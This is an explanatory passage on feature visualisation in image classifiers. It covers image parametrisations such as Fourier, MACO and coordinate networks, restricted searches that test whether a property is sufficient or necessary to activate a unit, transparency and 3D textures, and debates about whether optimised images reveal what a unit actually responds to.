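The two remaining effects are simpler. A parametrisation may produce only some images, such as those with a black border. Its parameters may also describe something other than a flat picture, such as a partly transparent image or the surface of a 3D model, which the parametrisation then turns into an ordinary image.

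### Why raw pixels produce fine patterns

Plain ascent on pixels produces noise made up of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness or colour changes sharply over a few pixels. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them. After enough steps, some of what the unit detects tends to appear too, but the high-frequency patterns dominate.

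Researchers do not fully understand the cause. Layers that skip positions seem to be an important part of it, like the first layer of InceptionV1, which moves its 7-by-7 window two pixels at a time. Along a row, pixels alternate between lying under four window positions and lying under three, so in two dimensions a pixel away from the border lies under 16, 12 or 9 windows. The pixel gradient adds up a contribution from each window, so its size tends to vary in a checkerboard pattern unrelated to what the unit detects. Pooling adds to the problem, because only the largest value in each pooling window receives any gradient. Each optimisation step then adds a little of this pattern to the image.

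Early remedies penalised differences between neighbouring pixels or blurred the image after each step. Both also suppress edges, which many units detect. Blurring the gradient instead is gentler, because sharp detail can still build up if the gradient consistently pushes towards it. *Feature Visualization* points out that blurring the gradient amounts to ordinary gradient ascent in a different parametrisation. Researchers can therefore choose the parametrisation directly.

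### Waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of different widths and directions. Each wave has a frequency (how many stripes fit across the image), a magnitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where the stripes lie). The Fourier transform F breaks an image down into waves, and its inverse F⁻¹ adds them up again. The Fourier parametrisation is

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

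where z holds one complex number per wave, w holds a fixed weight for each frequency, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The length of the complex number gives the wave's magnitude and its angle gives the phase.

In photographs, the magnitude of a wave is roughly proportional to 1/frequency. Setting w to 1/frequency therefore gives all the entries of z about equal energy when the image is a photograph. It also makes fine detail change more slowly, as A did for the two pixels. A wave with 100 stripes has a hundredth of the weight of a wave with one stripe, and AAᵀ squares the weight, so plain gradient ascent changes the finer wave 10,000 times more slowly for the same pixel gradient. Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, largely cancels one of the two factors of 100, so the ratio is nearer 100.

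The parametrisation uses waves because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and the correlation is much the same everywhere in the image. When the correlation is the same everywhere, the Fourier components are uncorrelated. Parameters that are uncorrelated and have equal energy are called whitened, and for these AAᵀ equals the covariance matrix of the photographs. Each step then favours the directions in which photographs vary most. The parametrisation therefore uses information about photographs, even though it excludes no image and the optimisation never uses a photograph.

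The Fourier transform leaves colours correlated. In most photographs, a pixel with a high red value also has high green and blue values. *Feature Visualization* deals with this by measuring the correlations in the training set and using a Cholesky decomposition, which writes the 3-by-3 covariance matrix C as LLᵀ. If c holds three uncorrelated colour parameters for a pixel, its red, green and blue values are Lc, and a gradient step on c moves the colour along C times the original gradient. Suppose each colour has a variance of 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.9. Multiplying by C then scales changes in overall brightness by 2.8 and changes in the balance of colours by 0.1. A strong colour contrast can therefore appear only if the gradient pushed towards it quite consistently.

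Filtering the gradient without changing the parameters has a similar effect. In their work on an image generator, Szokalski and Modrzejewski took the Fourier transform of the gradient at each step, divided each component by its frequency and transformed the result back. They noted that this steers the search towards smooth images without moving the local maxima.

### Shifts, rotations and rescaling

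Even with a good parametrisation, the optimised image may activate the unit only when every pixel is exactly in place. The standard remedy is to apply a small random transformation to the image before each pass through the network. Optimisation then maximises the average activation E[a(τ(g(θ)))] over random transformations τ, a goal researchers call transformation robustness.

Shifting the image between optimisation steps removes fine patterns such as checkerboards. A one-pixel shift swaps a checkerboard's light and dark squares, so if the pattern raises the activation at one step, it may well lower it at the next, and the updates towards it largely cancel. The same shift barely changes a broad curve, so the updates towards it add up.

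Requiring an image to work over a range of angles changes the objective itself, unlike preconditioning, so the peaks can move. The resulting image also can't show that the unit is sensitive to angle differences much smaller than that range.

Unless it states otherwise, *Feature Visualization* made its images with the following recipe. The parameters are Fourier components with decorrelated colours, and Adam adjusts them with a learning rate of 0.05 for 2,560 steps. At each step, the software

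1. pads the image by 16 pixels to avoid artefacts at the edges
2. shifts it by up to 16 pixels
3. rescales it by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
4. rotates it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5
5. shifts it again by up to 8 pixels
6. crops off the padding.

The images looked much better than those from raw pixels and formed in fewer steps. Combining the parametrisation with the random transformations improved them further. According to the article, a fair comparison is hard because each method has its own settings that affect the result.

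### Networks that turn coordinates into colours

Unlike the Fourier parametrisation, which can produce any image, a coordinate network can produce only some. It is a small neural network that takes a pixel's position (x, y) and returns its red, green and blue values. Running it at every position produces the whole image, and the parameters are the network's weights. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* uses an older name for these networks, compositional pattern-producing networks, and adjusts their weights by gradient ascent on a unit's activation in the vision model.

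A coordinate network with 8,451 weights can produce the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel image. With so few parameters, it can produce only a small fraction of the possible images. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same coordinates and so tend to get similar colours, which makes pixel-sized static hard to produce. Each weight affects the whole image, so the main shapes appear first and details later. The network can render the image at any resolution with the same weights.

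The resulting images have smooth bands of colour, a little like light paintings. Their appearance depends heavily on the design of the coordinate network, and deeper networks produce finer detail. Long flowing contours in such an image may come from the coordinate network rather than the unit. A lack of fine texture such as fur is also little evidence that the unit does not respond to fur, because the coordinate network may have been unable to draw it.

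### MACO: optimising only the phases

By the early 2020s, the Fourier recipe was failing on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it on a vision transformer to optimise ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. The team had not seen this in older networks such as VGG, and suspected that giving low frequencies more weight was not enough in very deep networks.

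Their solution, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave and optimises only its phase:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}), where r is the average of |F(photograph)| over ImageNet.

The only parameters are the phases φ, half as many numbers as before. Phases determine where edges lie, because an edge forms where many waves turn from dark to light. Experiments on human vision inspired the choice, since people recognise objects in an image mainly from its phases. MACO uses only two random transformations, adding uniform noise and taking a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average. A run takes 256 steps.

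This constraint is so strict that it excludes almost all photographs along with the static, because hardly any photograph has exactly the average magnitudes. Regular stripes concentrate their energy in a few frequencies, and out-of-focus pictures have little energy at high frequencies. MACO cannot fill a whole image with either, so it may misrepresent a unit that responds to them. Fel and colleagues acknowledged that an informative image, such as one that reveals a misleading cue the network relies on, may need to depart from the natural spectrum.

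The MACO paper compared MACO with the Fourier recipe on 500 class images for each of three networks, measuring how often each of six other classifiers recognised the intended class. For images made from FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the rates were 64% to 96% with MACO and 25% to 61% with Fourier. MACO's images were also closer to real photographs of the class, as measured by activations in the networks' intermediate layers. MACO's lead was small on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of photographs. For FlexiViT, MACO scored 230.7 and Fourier 250.3, where lower is better.

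The two methods used different random transformations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the magnitudes. A further test on FlexiViT came closer to isolating it by removing every transformation from both methods. Fourier then had the better FID (312.5, against 324.5 for MACO), while MACO was slightly ahead on closeness to real photographs. Most of MACO's advantage on these scores therefore seems to come from combining fixed magnitudes with cropping and noise. The transformations also reduced the class score that MACO's images reached, from 11.7 to about 5.

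Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images help people. They showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would activate a unit more. Participants who had seen MACO images for the unit were correct significantly more often than those who had seen Fourier images or no images. Fourier images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images. All the units were output classes such as "peacock" or "broccoli", so a participant who recognised the object could answer from general knowledge. The result is weaker evidence about units inside a network, which have no class names.

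### How MACO has fared since

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) used MACO to visualise features of varying complexity, because it gives more realistic images and keeps out high-frequency patterns. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) used it to visualise groups of neurons that had contributed to a classifier's decision.

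*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever in it activates a unit. It compares raw pixel, Fourier and MACO parametrisations by eye on InceptionV1, with MACO keeping the Fourier magnitudes of the starting photograph. Raw pixels gave adversarial noise. Fourier and MACO both made meaningful changes, but MACO's images were slightly noisier and had less contrast. The article calls MACO "over-constrained" for this purpose and uses Fourier for its other experiments, though it says MACO may suit deeper networks.

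Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, tested both parametrisations on five networks while evaluating their own method, which matches the activation statistics of photographs. They optimised images for classes, then classified them with the same network and with CLIP, which had played no part in making them. The table gives the percentage of images that each model assigned to the intended class.

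| Network | Same network, Fourier | Same network, MACO | CLIP, Fourier | CLIP, MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1 | 66.1 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 | 44.3 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 10.3 | 17.5 |

MACO did better than Fourier in every comparison but one. Still, four of the five networks misclassified most of the MACO images optimised for them. This can happen when an image raises the score for its own class but raises another class's score more. CLIP recognised 65% to 71% of real photographs from the same dataset, a far higher share than for either kind of optimised image.

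These figures are hard to reconcile with the high recognition rates that Fel and colleagues reported. The two teams studied different networks and used different resolutions, 512 pixels in 2023 and 224 in 2025. Either difference could have affected the results, but neither team tested this. The quality of MACO's images seems to depend heavily on the settings.

MACO was also the standard method that people rated poorly in the DINOv3 study by Zhou and colleagues, who observed that its images often still contained high-frequency artefacts. Fixing the magnitudes limits the total amount of fine detail, but optimisation can still adjust the phases so that this detail forms patterns unlike those in photographs.

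Phase may matter less to networks than it does to people. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) combined the phases of one photograph with the magnitudes of another and recorded how two small classifiers labelled the result. The classifiers chose the class of the photograph that supplied the phases about 14% of the time. The same kind of swap inside the networks changed the prediction to that class about 75% of the time. The first result weakens the argument from human vision, because a network may rely on properties of the magnitudes that MACO holds fixed. It doesn't show that MACO fails, since MACO adjusts the phases to suit its magnitudes instead of borrowing them from another image.

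### Faster search or a different outcome

*Feature Visualization* left open whether its parametrisation only speeds up the search or also changes which image the search finds. If it only speeds up the search, optimising raw pixels for long enough would produce the same image, and the unit would determine the image's content. If it also selects among local maxima, there are other images that may activate the unit just as strongly, and the parametrisation partly determines which one the researcher sees.

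The article has evidence for both views. Ascent on raw pixels keeps improving with exponentially more steps, so it has not reached a peak and may just be slow. But with all other priors switched off, the new parametrisation still seems to reduce high-frequency patterns, which suggests that it affects the outcome too. Eight years later, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* still described the Fourier parametrisation only as "potentially altering the basins of attraction".

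Bladon and Bent give an example from their model of brain responses, in which they divided the predicted response of the brain's face area by the average response of the other areas. Optimising at the full 256 by 256 pixels from the start gave a ratio of 3.59. Starting at 64 by 64 and moving up through 128 to 256 gave 13.33, although the final stage allowed the same images. They suggest that the coarse start fixes the overall structure before fine texture becomes available. The sequence of resolutions clearly changed the final image, but a longer run at full resolution might still have reached a similar ratio.

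A more direct test would be to take a finished image from the Fourier parametrisation and continue the ascent on its raw pixels, without random transformations. If the activation soon rose much higher as noise spread over the image, the finished image was not at a local maximum. If the image barely changed over a long run, it would probably be close to one.

Researchers can write down what an explicit penalty favours. Zhou and colleagues show that maximising a(x) − λR(x), where R is the penalty and λ its strength, is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The factor exp(−λR(x)) acts as a prior over images, so the result reflects both the unit and the penalty. A preconditioner has no such formula, and the images it favours depend on the starting point, the step size and when the run stops.

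Whichever view is right, a researcher can run the image through the network to confirm that it activates the unit. The open question matters mainly for interpreting what is missing from the image. An image from the Fourier parametrisation may lack fine texture because the run was too short for texture to develop, and a MACO image may lack large plain areas because the fixed magnitudes prevented them. Before counting a missing property as evidence against an interpretation, a researcher should check that the parametrisation can produce it, for instance by optimising an image for a unit known to respond to that property.

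Properties that do appear need a similar check. If images for many unrelated units all have the same smooth bands or range of colours, the parametrisation is the likely cause. Repeating the run with a parametrisation that has different biases helps to separate the effects of the parametrisation from those of the unit. For example, images for curve detectors contain comb-like lines. Fine lines build up slowly in a Fourier run, so finding them there is good evidence that the unit's gradient pushes towards them. A coordinate network might be unable to draw them, so their absence from its images would be weak evidence against this.

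## Parametrisations that put an interpretation to the test

A parametrisation that cannot produce certain images is a drawback when looking for an interpretation of a feature, but useful when testing one. A researcher can build one parametrisation that produces only images with the proposed property and another that produces only images without it, then run gradient ascent in each and compare the feature's activations. This comparison does not depend on anyone recognising what the images show.

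### Searching with and without the property

Suppose a researcher thinks that a unit detects vertical stripes, like those of railings or a picket fence. The Fourier parametrisation suits this interpretation because it builds every image from striped waves. Adding a mask m, which is 1 for each wave to keep and 0 for each wave to remove, gives

x = F⁻¹(m ⊙ w ⊙ z).

One mask keeps only the waves whose stripes are within 15 degrees of vertical, and a second mask removes those waves and keeps the rest. A zero in either mask rules out changes to the image that preconditioning would only slow. Software often keeps pixel values in range by passing each one through a squashing function, which can spoil the second mask. The function creates new waves, so two sets of diagonal stripes can produce vertical ones. Lowering the contrast of the whole image instead avoids the problem.

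The drawn curves for unit 3b:379 were also a restricted set, but one small enough to cover with a grid. Other properties, such as "a dog looking at the camera", are hard to write as a formula. Researchers can describe these in words and give the description to a text-to-image model. They can also have a language model write the description, as in *Letting the neural code speak* (2026).

A property is sufficient if every image with it activates the unit strongly, and necessary if no image without it does. These are strict versions of generality and purity, which allow exceptions. To test sufficiency, the parametrisation should produce images with the property and as little else as possible, because gradient ascent will add anything else that raises the activation. To test necessity, it should produce images that lack the property but are otherwise as varied as possible, because the claim covers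 all images without the property.

Even within a narrow set of images, gradient ascent finds only the image that activates the unit most. It can show that some vertical stripes activate the unit, but not that all of them do. To test whether they all do, the researcher can run gradient descent in the same set to find the lowest activation, holding the contrast fixed so that the stripes cannot fade out. If the lowest activation is still high, the property is sufficient in the strict sense.

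Activations have no natural scale, so the obvious way to judge whether one is high is to compare it with the activations that photographs reach. The result depends on the size of the photograph collection. Ding and colleagues screened over 41 million crops of photographs with their model of mouse neurons, and only 0.006% produced at least 85% of the response to the best optimised image. A small collection could easily contain no such photograph, so a researcher should report how many photographs were used.

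### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 50,000 photographs, the 100 that most activate the supposed stripe unit produce an average activation of 12. The best of ten unrestricted runs reaches 40, compared with 34 for the best of ten runs with only vertical stripes and 5 for the best of ten without them.

Stripes alone give 85% of the unrestricted activation (34 versus 40) and nearly three times that of the top photographs, so some vertical stripes are enough to activate the unit strongly. Without vertical stripes, the search reaches less than half the activation of the top photographs, which suggests that strong activation requires them. Something else seems to add a little to the unrestricted activation, and the unrestricted image may show what it is.

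The two restricted searches could have turned out differently:

| Only vertical stripes | No vertical stripes | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 5 | Stripes are sufficient and apparently necessary |
| 34 | 33 | Stripes are sufficient but not necessary; the unit may have a second trigger, or respond to stripes at any angle |
| 4 | 33 | Stripes are not necessary and apparently not sufficient; they may just accompany the real trigger in photographs |
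| 4 | 5 | The unit may need stripes together with something else, or both searches may have failed |

The high numbers are more trustworthy than the low ones, because a low activation means only that the search found nothing better.

If the stripe-free image that reached 33 is unrecognisable static, the unit can activate strongly without stripes, but stripes may still be necessary in photographs. To test this, the researcher can remove the vertical waves from the top 100 photographs and run them through the network again. If their average activation falls from 12 to 2, while removing the same amount of horizontal detail lowers it only to 11, the unit's response to photographs depends on vertical stripes.

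Bladon and Bent made a comparison of this kind in their model of brain responses, optimising images for the brain's face area once in colour and once in greyscale. The colour image produced a predicted response of 0.343 and the greyscale one 0.339, both about four times the response to a photograph of a face and nearly nine times the response to a line drawing of one. Colour is therefore not necessary for a strong predicted response. This conclusion is fairly safe because the search restricted to greyscale still produced a high response. Bladon and Bent attributed the small advantage of colour to fine pink and teal texture laid over the face, and considered the greyscale figure a better measure of the response to faces.

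### When a low activation means a failed search

Let S be a restricted set of images and x̂ the best image that a search in S has found. Then

a(x̂) ≤ max over S of a(x) ≤ max over all images of a(x).

Each search gives only a lower limit on the maximum possible value. If the stripe search had reached 34 and the unrestricted search only 30, the unrestricted search must have missed its maximum, because every striped image was also available to it. But the formula provides no way to detect a similar failure in the stripe search.

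Such failures can be common, as Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, found when they tried to make a classifier mistake one object for another. They placed 3D models of objects such as school buses in front of a virtual camera and adjusted only six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. The classifier was Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1. For each object they chose 50 wrong classes that random search had already produced, so they knew that suitable poses existed. They then ran 50 trials for each class with each of three methods, and recorded how often the classifier gave the intended wrong answer:

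| Search method | Median success rate |
|---|---|
| Random search | 78% |
| Gradient ascent, with the gradient estimated by moving the object slightly | 92% |
| Gradient ascent, with the gradient from a differentiable renderer | 32% |

A renderer is a program that turns a 3D scene into an image. The differentiable renderer produced surprisingly noisy gradients and cruder images, so Alcorn and colleagues caution against comparing it directly with the other methods. Still, someone who had used only that method might have concluded that most of these mistakes were rare or impossible. With so few parameters, random search or grid search is a useful check on gradient ascent.

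Another check is a positive control, a case with a known answer. The search without vertical stripes should succeed on a unit known to respond to horizontal ones. The researcher could also take the best unrestricted image, remove its vertical stripes, and continue the ascent from there. If the activation climbs well above 5, the original runs had stopped too soon.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly shape alone could activate neurons in a model of monkey area V4, a middle stage of visual processing. They used gradient ascent to deform a sheet or sphere without texture or colour, under a fixed light. Penalties kept the surface smooth and stopped the mesh triangles from collapsing. As a positive control, they first tried the method on simulated cells whose best image they knew, and it recovered the right striped patterns with activations close to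 the maximum.

For the V4 neurons that Elumalai and colleagues examined, the shapes looked much like images optimised without this restriction but gave lower activations. They attributed the difference to the missing texture, since V4 neurons are thought to encode both texture and shape. That is plausible, but the smoothness penalties or the fixed light could also have kept the search from finding a better shape. Success with simple striped patterns doesn't rule this out. Optimising a texture on the finished shapes would be a direct test. Elumalai and colleagues also picked neurons whose optimised images already looked like shapes, so the results don't indicate how often shape is enough in V4 as a whole.

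### Transparency as a test of which parts matter

Restricted searches require the researcher to name a property in advance. Transparency helps with the more open question of how much of an optimised image the unit needs. An image optimised for a single neuron doesn't show which areas strongly affect the activation and which barely do. This isn't a problem for a whole channel, because copies of the pattern fill the image.

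*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives every pixel an opacity α between 0 and 1 in addition to its colour I. Vision networks accept only ordinary images, so the software lays the picture over a background B:

O = αI + (1 − α)B.

The network receives the painted colour where α is 1 and the background where α is 0. If the background were always black, a transparent pixel would be a black pixel, and the unit might respond to black. The software therefore uses a new random background at every step.

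The gradient shows how random backgrounds affect the result. The derivative of the activation a with respect to a pixel's opacity is

∂a/∂α = (∂a/∂O) · (I − B).

To a first approximation, this is the gain from replacing the background colour with the painted one. Its average over many backgrounds is positive only where the painted colour tends to activate the unit more than a random colour would.

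By itself, this would still make the whole image opaque, because an opaque image gives the optimisation control over every pixel. The article therefore replaces the objective a with

a × (1 − mean(α)).

If an image is divided into 100 equal patches, 50 opaque and 50 transparent, making one more patch opaque reduces the second factor from 0.50 to 0.49. This raises the score only if the activation rises by more than about 2%. With 90 opaque patches, the factor would fall from 0.10 to 0.09, and the activation would have to rise by more than about 11%. A fully opaque image scores zero however strongly it activates the unit. The optimisation therefore keeps the patches that contribute most opaque and makes the rest transparent.

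This could help with the unit whose top photographs all show dogs looking into the camera. If the finished image contains an opaque eye and little else, the eye is probably what matters. If it contains a whole face, the other parts of the face raise the activation by enough to outweigh the penalty on opacity. But a transparent area may still have some effect. Dozens of patches that each add 1% would all disappear, although together they matter. A researcher can also paste the opaque part into photographs that leave the unit inactive, to see whether it activates the unit there too.

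Transparency also depends on the backgrounds. The article reports no meaningful difference between photographs and several kinds of noise, as long as they were random enough, and uses smooth noise. This is more reassuring about what activates a unit than about what suppresses it. Suppose a unit responds to eyes except when there is writing next to them. Smooth noise never contains writing, so the area around the eye would be transparent even though its content can matter. A notebook published with the article also includes adversarial backgrounds. Backgrounds optimised to lower the activation would be a stricter test.

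### Textures, poses and lighting

The article extends the same idea to 3D objects. Computer graphics represents an object as a mesh of small triangles covered by a texture, a flat image wrapped around it. At each step the software renders the object from a random camera position and computes the gradient for the pixels of that view. Each pixel corresponds to a known point of the texture, so the software can pass the gradient back and update the texture. If R(t, v) is the picture of the object with texture t from viewpoint v, the method maximises the average of a(R(t, v)) over random viewpoints, without changing the shape.

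Rendering at every step matters because an image optimised flat and then wrapped around the object has visible seams and patterns that vary in size and direction. The method could test whether a surface pattern is enough to activate a unit on an object of the wrong shape. For instance, a supposed dog-head unit might respond strongly to a rabbit with the right fur.

This 2018 work on 3D objects was largely artistic and did not use the textures to test an interpretation. The researchers covered a model rabbit with patterns for various units and with the styles of paintings by Van Gogh and Kandinsky, and had one painted rabbit 3D-printed. A texture can also work from many viewpoints without being recognisable. Alcorn and colleagues describe earlier research that optimised textures to make a classifier mislabel an object from a wide range of angles.

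In 2020, Olah and colleagues suggested a more direct use of 3D models, rendering a dog head from different angles to test one unit of InceptionV1. They believed that the unit detects dog heads in any pose, although its optimised image shows a head with impossible geometry. They did not report a result, but if they are right, the unit's tuning curve for angle should be nearly flat, unlike the bell-shaped curves of the curve detectors.

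A flat curve would not show which property of the head matters, so the test also needs images that each lack one property but are otherwise the same. In *Clustering of 3D and 2D Shape Information in Area V4*, Nielsen (2019) tested monkey neurons with shaded 3D shapes, each paired with a flat silhouette that had the same outline. A stronger response to the shaded version can't be due to the outline. For the dog-head unit, the matching images would be the same head without fur, and a flat cut-out with the same outline and fur.

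Later studies have mostly optimised pose, shape or lighting to find classifiers' mistakes rather than to interpret the units inside them. They still bear on sufficiency, because a unit that detects school buses should respond to a school bus in any pose. Alcorn and colleagues drew random poses for 30 objects, and Inception-v3 recognised the median object in only 3.09% of them. It was right 83% of the time when the objects were upright and at a moderate distance, so the 3D models were realistic enough. The random poses included upside-down and very distant objects, but turning a correctly classified object by as little as 8 degrees could also cause a mistake. "School bus in a familiar pose" therefore describes what the class score responds to better than "school bus" does. Newer networks may differ, as *RenderBender* (2024), a survey of such attacks, cites a 2022 study in which a vision transformer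 withstood changes of pose better than a convolutional network did.

Lighting can also change a model's response. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018), changing only the light on an object made a classifier label it as a miniskirt or a water tower, and one lighting arrangement caused mistakes from several angles. Elumalai and colleagues varied the pose and lighting of a shape they had optimised for one model V4 neuron. The neuron tolerated moderate rotation but responded strongly only when the light came from near the front, slightly above and to the right. The shape's curved surface was visible under almost every light, so describing the neuron as responding to curved surfaces would leave out the shading it also needs.

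A search that changes too much can remove the property being tested. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) adjusted 2,256 parameters of a scene with a stop sign, including the camera, the sun and the positions of points on the sign, to lower the scores for "street sign" and "traffic light". If the sign is bent far enough out of shape, a low score may be correct. A researcher would have to check that people still recognise the sign before treating such a result as evidence against sufficiency.

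### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* keeps the image close to a particular photograph x₀. It starts the ascent there and maximises

a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖,

where h gives the activations of an early layer and τ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images. If λ is too small, new patterns spread over the whole picture, and if it is too large, nothing visibly changes. The useful range differs between networks but varies little from one photograph to another.

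The method measures distance in an early layer rather than in pixels. A faint pattern across the background changes each pixel only slightly, so it adds little to the pixel distance. But it also creates faint edges, which units in early layers respond to, so it adds a lot to the distance measured there. As a result, the changes concentrate on areas that already affect the activation of the unit being studied.

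Accentuation can suggest why a network misclassified a photograph. InceptionV1 labelled one picture of a barber shop as a truck, and changing the image to increase the truck score turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. This suggests that the curtain contributed to the error, which a researcher can test by painting out the curtain and checking whether the truck score falls.

The changed image can also be misleading, because the amount of change is a poor measure of how much of the feature the original photograph contained. Starting from a photograph of an iguana, the method readily produced school-bus features, although "school bus" was among the classes whose scores the photograph lowered most. Conversely, a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly may hardly change.

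The article addresses this by showing the changes only where an attribution map indicates that the original photograph contributed to the activation. A map scaled to its own highest value always highlights something, even in a photograph without the feature, so the article sets the scale from a large collection of photographs. The changes to an irrelevant photograph can then be hidden completely. With this method, the conclusion depends on the attribution map as well as the optimised image.

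As a further check, the researchers replaced more and more of the network's learned weights with random ones. The accentuated images of a bird first changed towards seemingly random targets instead of the intended bird classes, and eventually stopped changing. The original results therefore depended on what the network had learned.

The article also tested whether accentuation helps people predict activations. For each of 50 units in layer 4e, the test used a photograph that activated the unit strongly but produced layer activations unlike those of the unit's top photograph. Participants chose which of two similar image patches would activate the unit, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 50.3% of the time without help, 55.9% after seeing the unit's top photograph, and 58.4% after seeing the accentuated image. The article reports a statistically significant benefit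 (p = 0.021). But the standard errors are about 5 percentage points, twice the gap between accentuated images and photographs, so the advantage over photographs is uncertain.

### Checking directions that already have a name

Researchers choose the interpretation of a concept direction before they find the direction. To find one for "car", a researcher trains a simple classifier to separate a network's activations for photographs with and without cars, and takes the direction that separates them best. Even if the classifier does well on new photographs, the direction may not represent cars.

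*Probing the Probes* shows how unsafe that is. For each of 148 concepts, it trained a second classifier whose positive examples were all photographs that the first had wrongly labelled as containing the concept. The second classifier for "car" was therefore trained without any photographs of cars. On the real task, the second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the originals and 50% for guessing. The two classifiers' directions for each concept were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical.

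Optimised images suggested what the car direction had picked up. Besides parts of cars, they showed roads and vegetation, and so did the images for the second direction, u. Removing the part that the two directions share,

v′ = v − (v·u)u,

made the roads and plants much less prominent. The paper found optimised images more useful for exposing such associations than the top photographs, in which cars and roads appear together.

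The paper then tested the suspicion without looking at optimised images, by replacing the backgrounds of the test photographs with random ones that did not contain the concept. The accuracy of the ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. The accuracy of directions trained to match the object's outline, whose optimised images contained less background, fell only from 63% to 59%. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may account for part of the larger drop.

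Many directions for "building" responded to something in the upper corners of photographs, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Heat maps showed this clearly, but optimised images and the other visualisations did not. A direction can therefore have unwanted associations even when its optimised image looks clean.

### Exploration and confirmation

A more general objection concerns how researchers developed their visualisation methods. Crook (2021), in *Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization*, an essay for the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, points out that optimisation happens at two levels. The software adjusts the image to raise the activation, while researchers adjust the software, keeping the changes that make the images easier to understand. Crook compares this to a psychologist who tries different analyses until one gives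 a significant result. If researchers select methods because they produce intelligible images, the images can't confirm that networks learn intelligible features. Crook sees feature visualisation as a valuable form of exploration that shows the most intelligible part of what a unit does.

Researchers work to remove the fine patterns, but Crook notes that nobody has proved that networks don't use them to classify real photographs. A method that suppresses these patterns may therefore hide something the network uses.

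Intelligibility is still an explicit aim. Görgün and colleagues promise "more understandable" visualisations in their paper's subtitle. Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face-area images in their main figure with the clearest face their method had ever produced, and said so in the caption. They found that the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and recommended choosing representative images by inspection. Choosing images this way is reasonable for an illustration, but they count for less as evidence that the area responds to faces, because the choice favours the expected answer.

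The objection is strongest against broad claims, such as that most units are understandable, and weaker against claims about differences between units. Tuning a method to remove static doesn't tune it to draw curves for one unit and dog faces for another. Bladon and Bent used the same settings for seven brain areas and got small edges for one, streaks for another and facial features for a third. The settings alone can't explain those differences. This defence fails if a researcher adjusts the settings for each unit until the expected image appears. It is also weaker when a generative model guides the search because, as Bladon and Bent point out, a face may then come from what the model has learned about faces.

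A restricted search can avoid the problem if the researcher fixes the method and the criterion before running it. For the stripe unit, a written plan would specify

- the masks, the optimiser, the number of steps and the number of runs
- the photographs that serve as the yardstick
- the positive control, and the activation it must reach for a low result to count
- the result that would refute the interpretation, such as an image without vertical stripes that activates the unit more than the top photographs do.

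The researcher can adjust the settings freely on some units, then apply them unchanged to others. The appearance of the images does not affect the outcome.

Published work already contains parts of such a plan. Ding and colleagues judged their optimised images by a numerical threshold, not by appearance, and tested them on real neurons. They also made two sets of control images that differed from the neuron's best image by the same amount, measured in pixels, one using random changes and the other using patches of photographs. Both sets produced much weaker responses, so the neurons were responding to the particular patterns in the optimised images, not to any image close to the best one. Zimmermann and colleagues designed a task for people in which the unit's activations determine the right answer. They found no evidence that a widely used visualisation method gave a better causal understanding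 than simpler alternatives, even though researchers had spent years making its images easier to understand.

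## The argument that optimised images show causes

The argument that an optimised image contains information about causes rests on how the image is made, though people may still learn little about causes from it. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* argued that optimisation separates what causes a unit's activation from what merely accompanies the cause. Olah and colleagues (2020) explained that everything in the image is there because it made the unit more active. A photograph of a dog may contain grass because the photographer was in a park, but if grass appears in an image optimised from noise, the unit's gradient must have put it there. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made the same argument for unit 3b:379, saying that "running it in reverse" produces a curve.

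The argument has three steps:

1. The optimiser changes the image only in ways that raise the unit's activation.
2. So whatever appears in the image raises the activation.
3. So whatever appears in the image is what the unit responds to in ordinary images.

If all three hold, a researcher needs neither a large photograph collection nor a hypothesis to start from. The image alone reveals the cause.

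### A dog head or its parts

Unit 4b:409 of InceptionV1 shows why researchers find the argument persuasive. The photographs that activate it show dog heads. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on the same research, Olah asked how anyone could know that the unit is a dog-head detector and not a snout detector that happens to receive input from a large area, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. The photographs fit all three interpretations.

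The optimised image shows a snout, eyes and fur, arranged roughly as they are on a head. Olah concluded that the unit responds to this combination, "something more like a dog head". Adding eyes would not have raised the activation if the unit responded only to snouts, and fur alone would have been enough if it responded only to fur. The image therefore counts against both alternatives, provided that the eyes and the snout do raise the activation.

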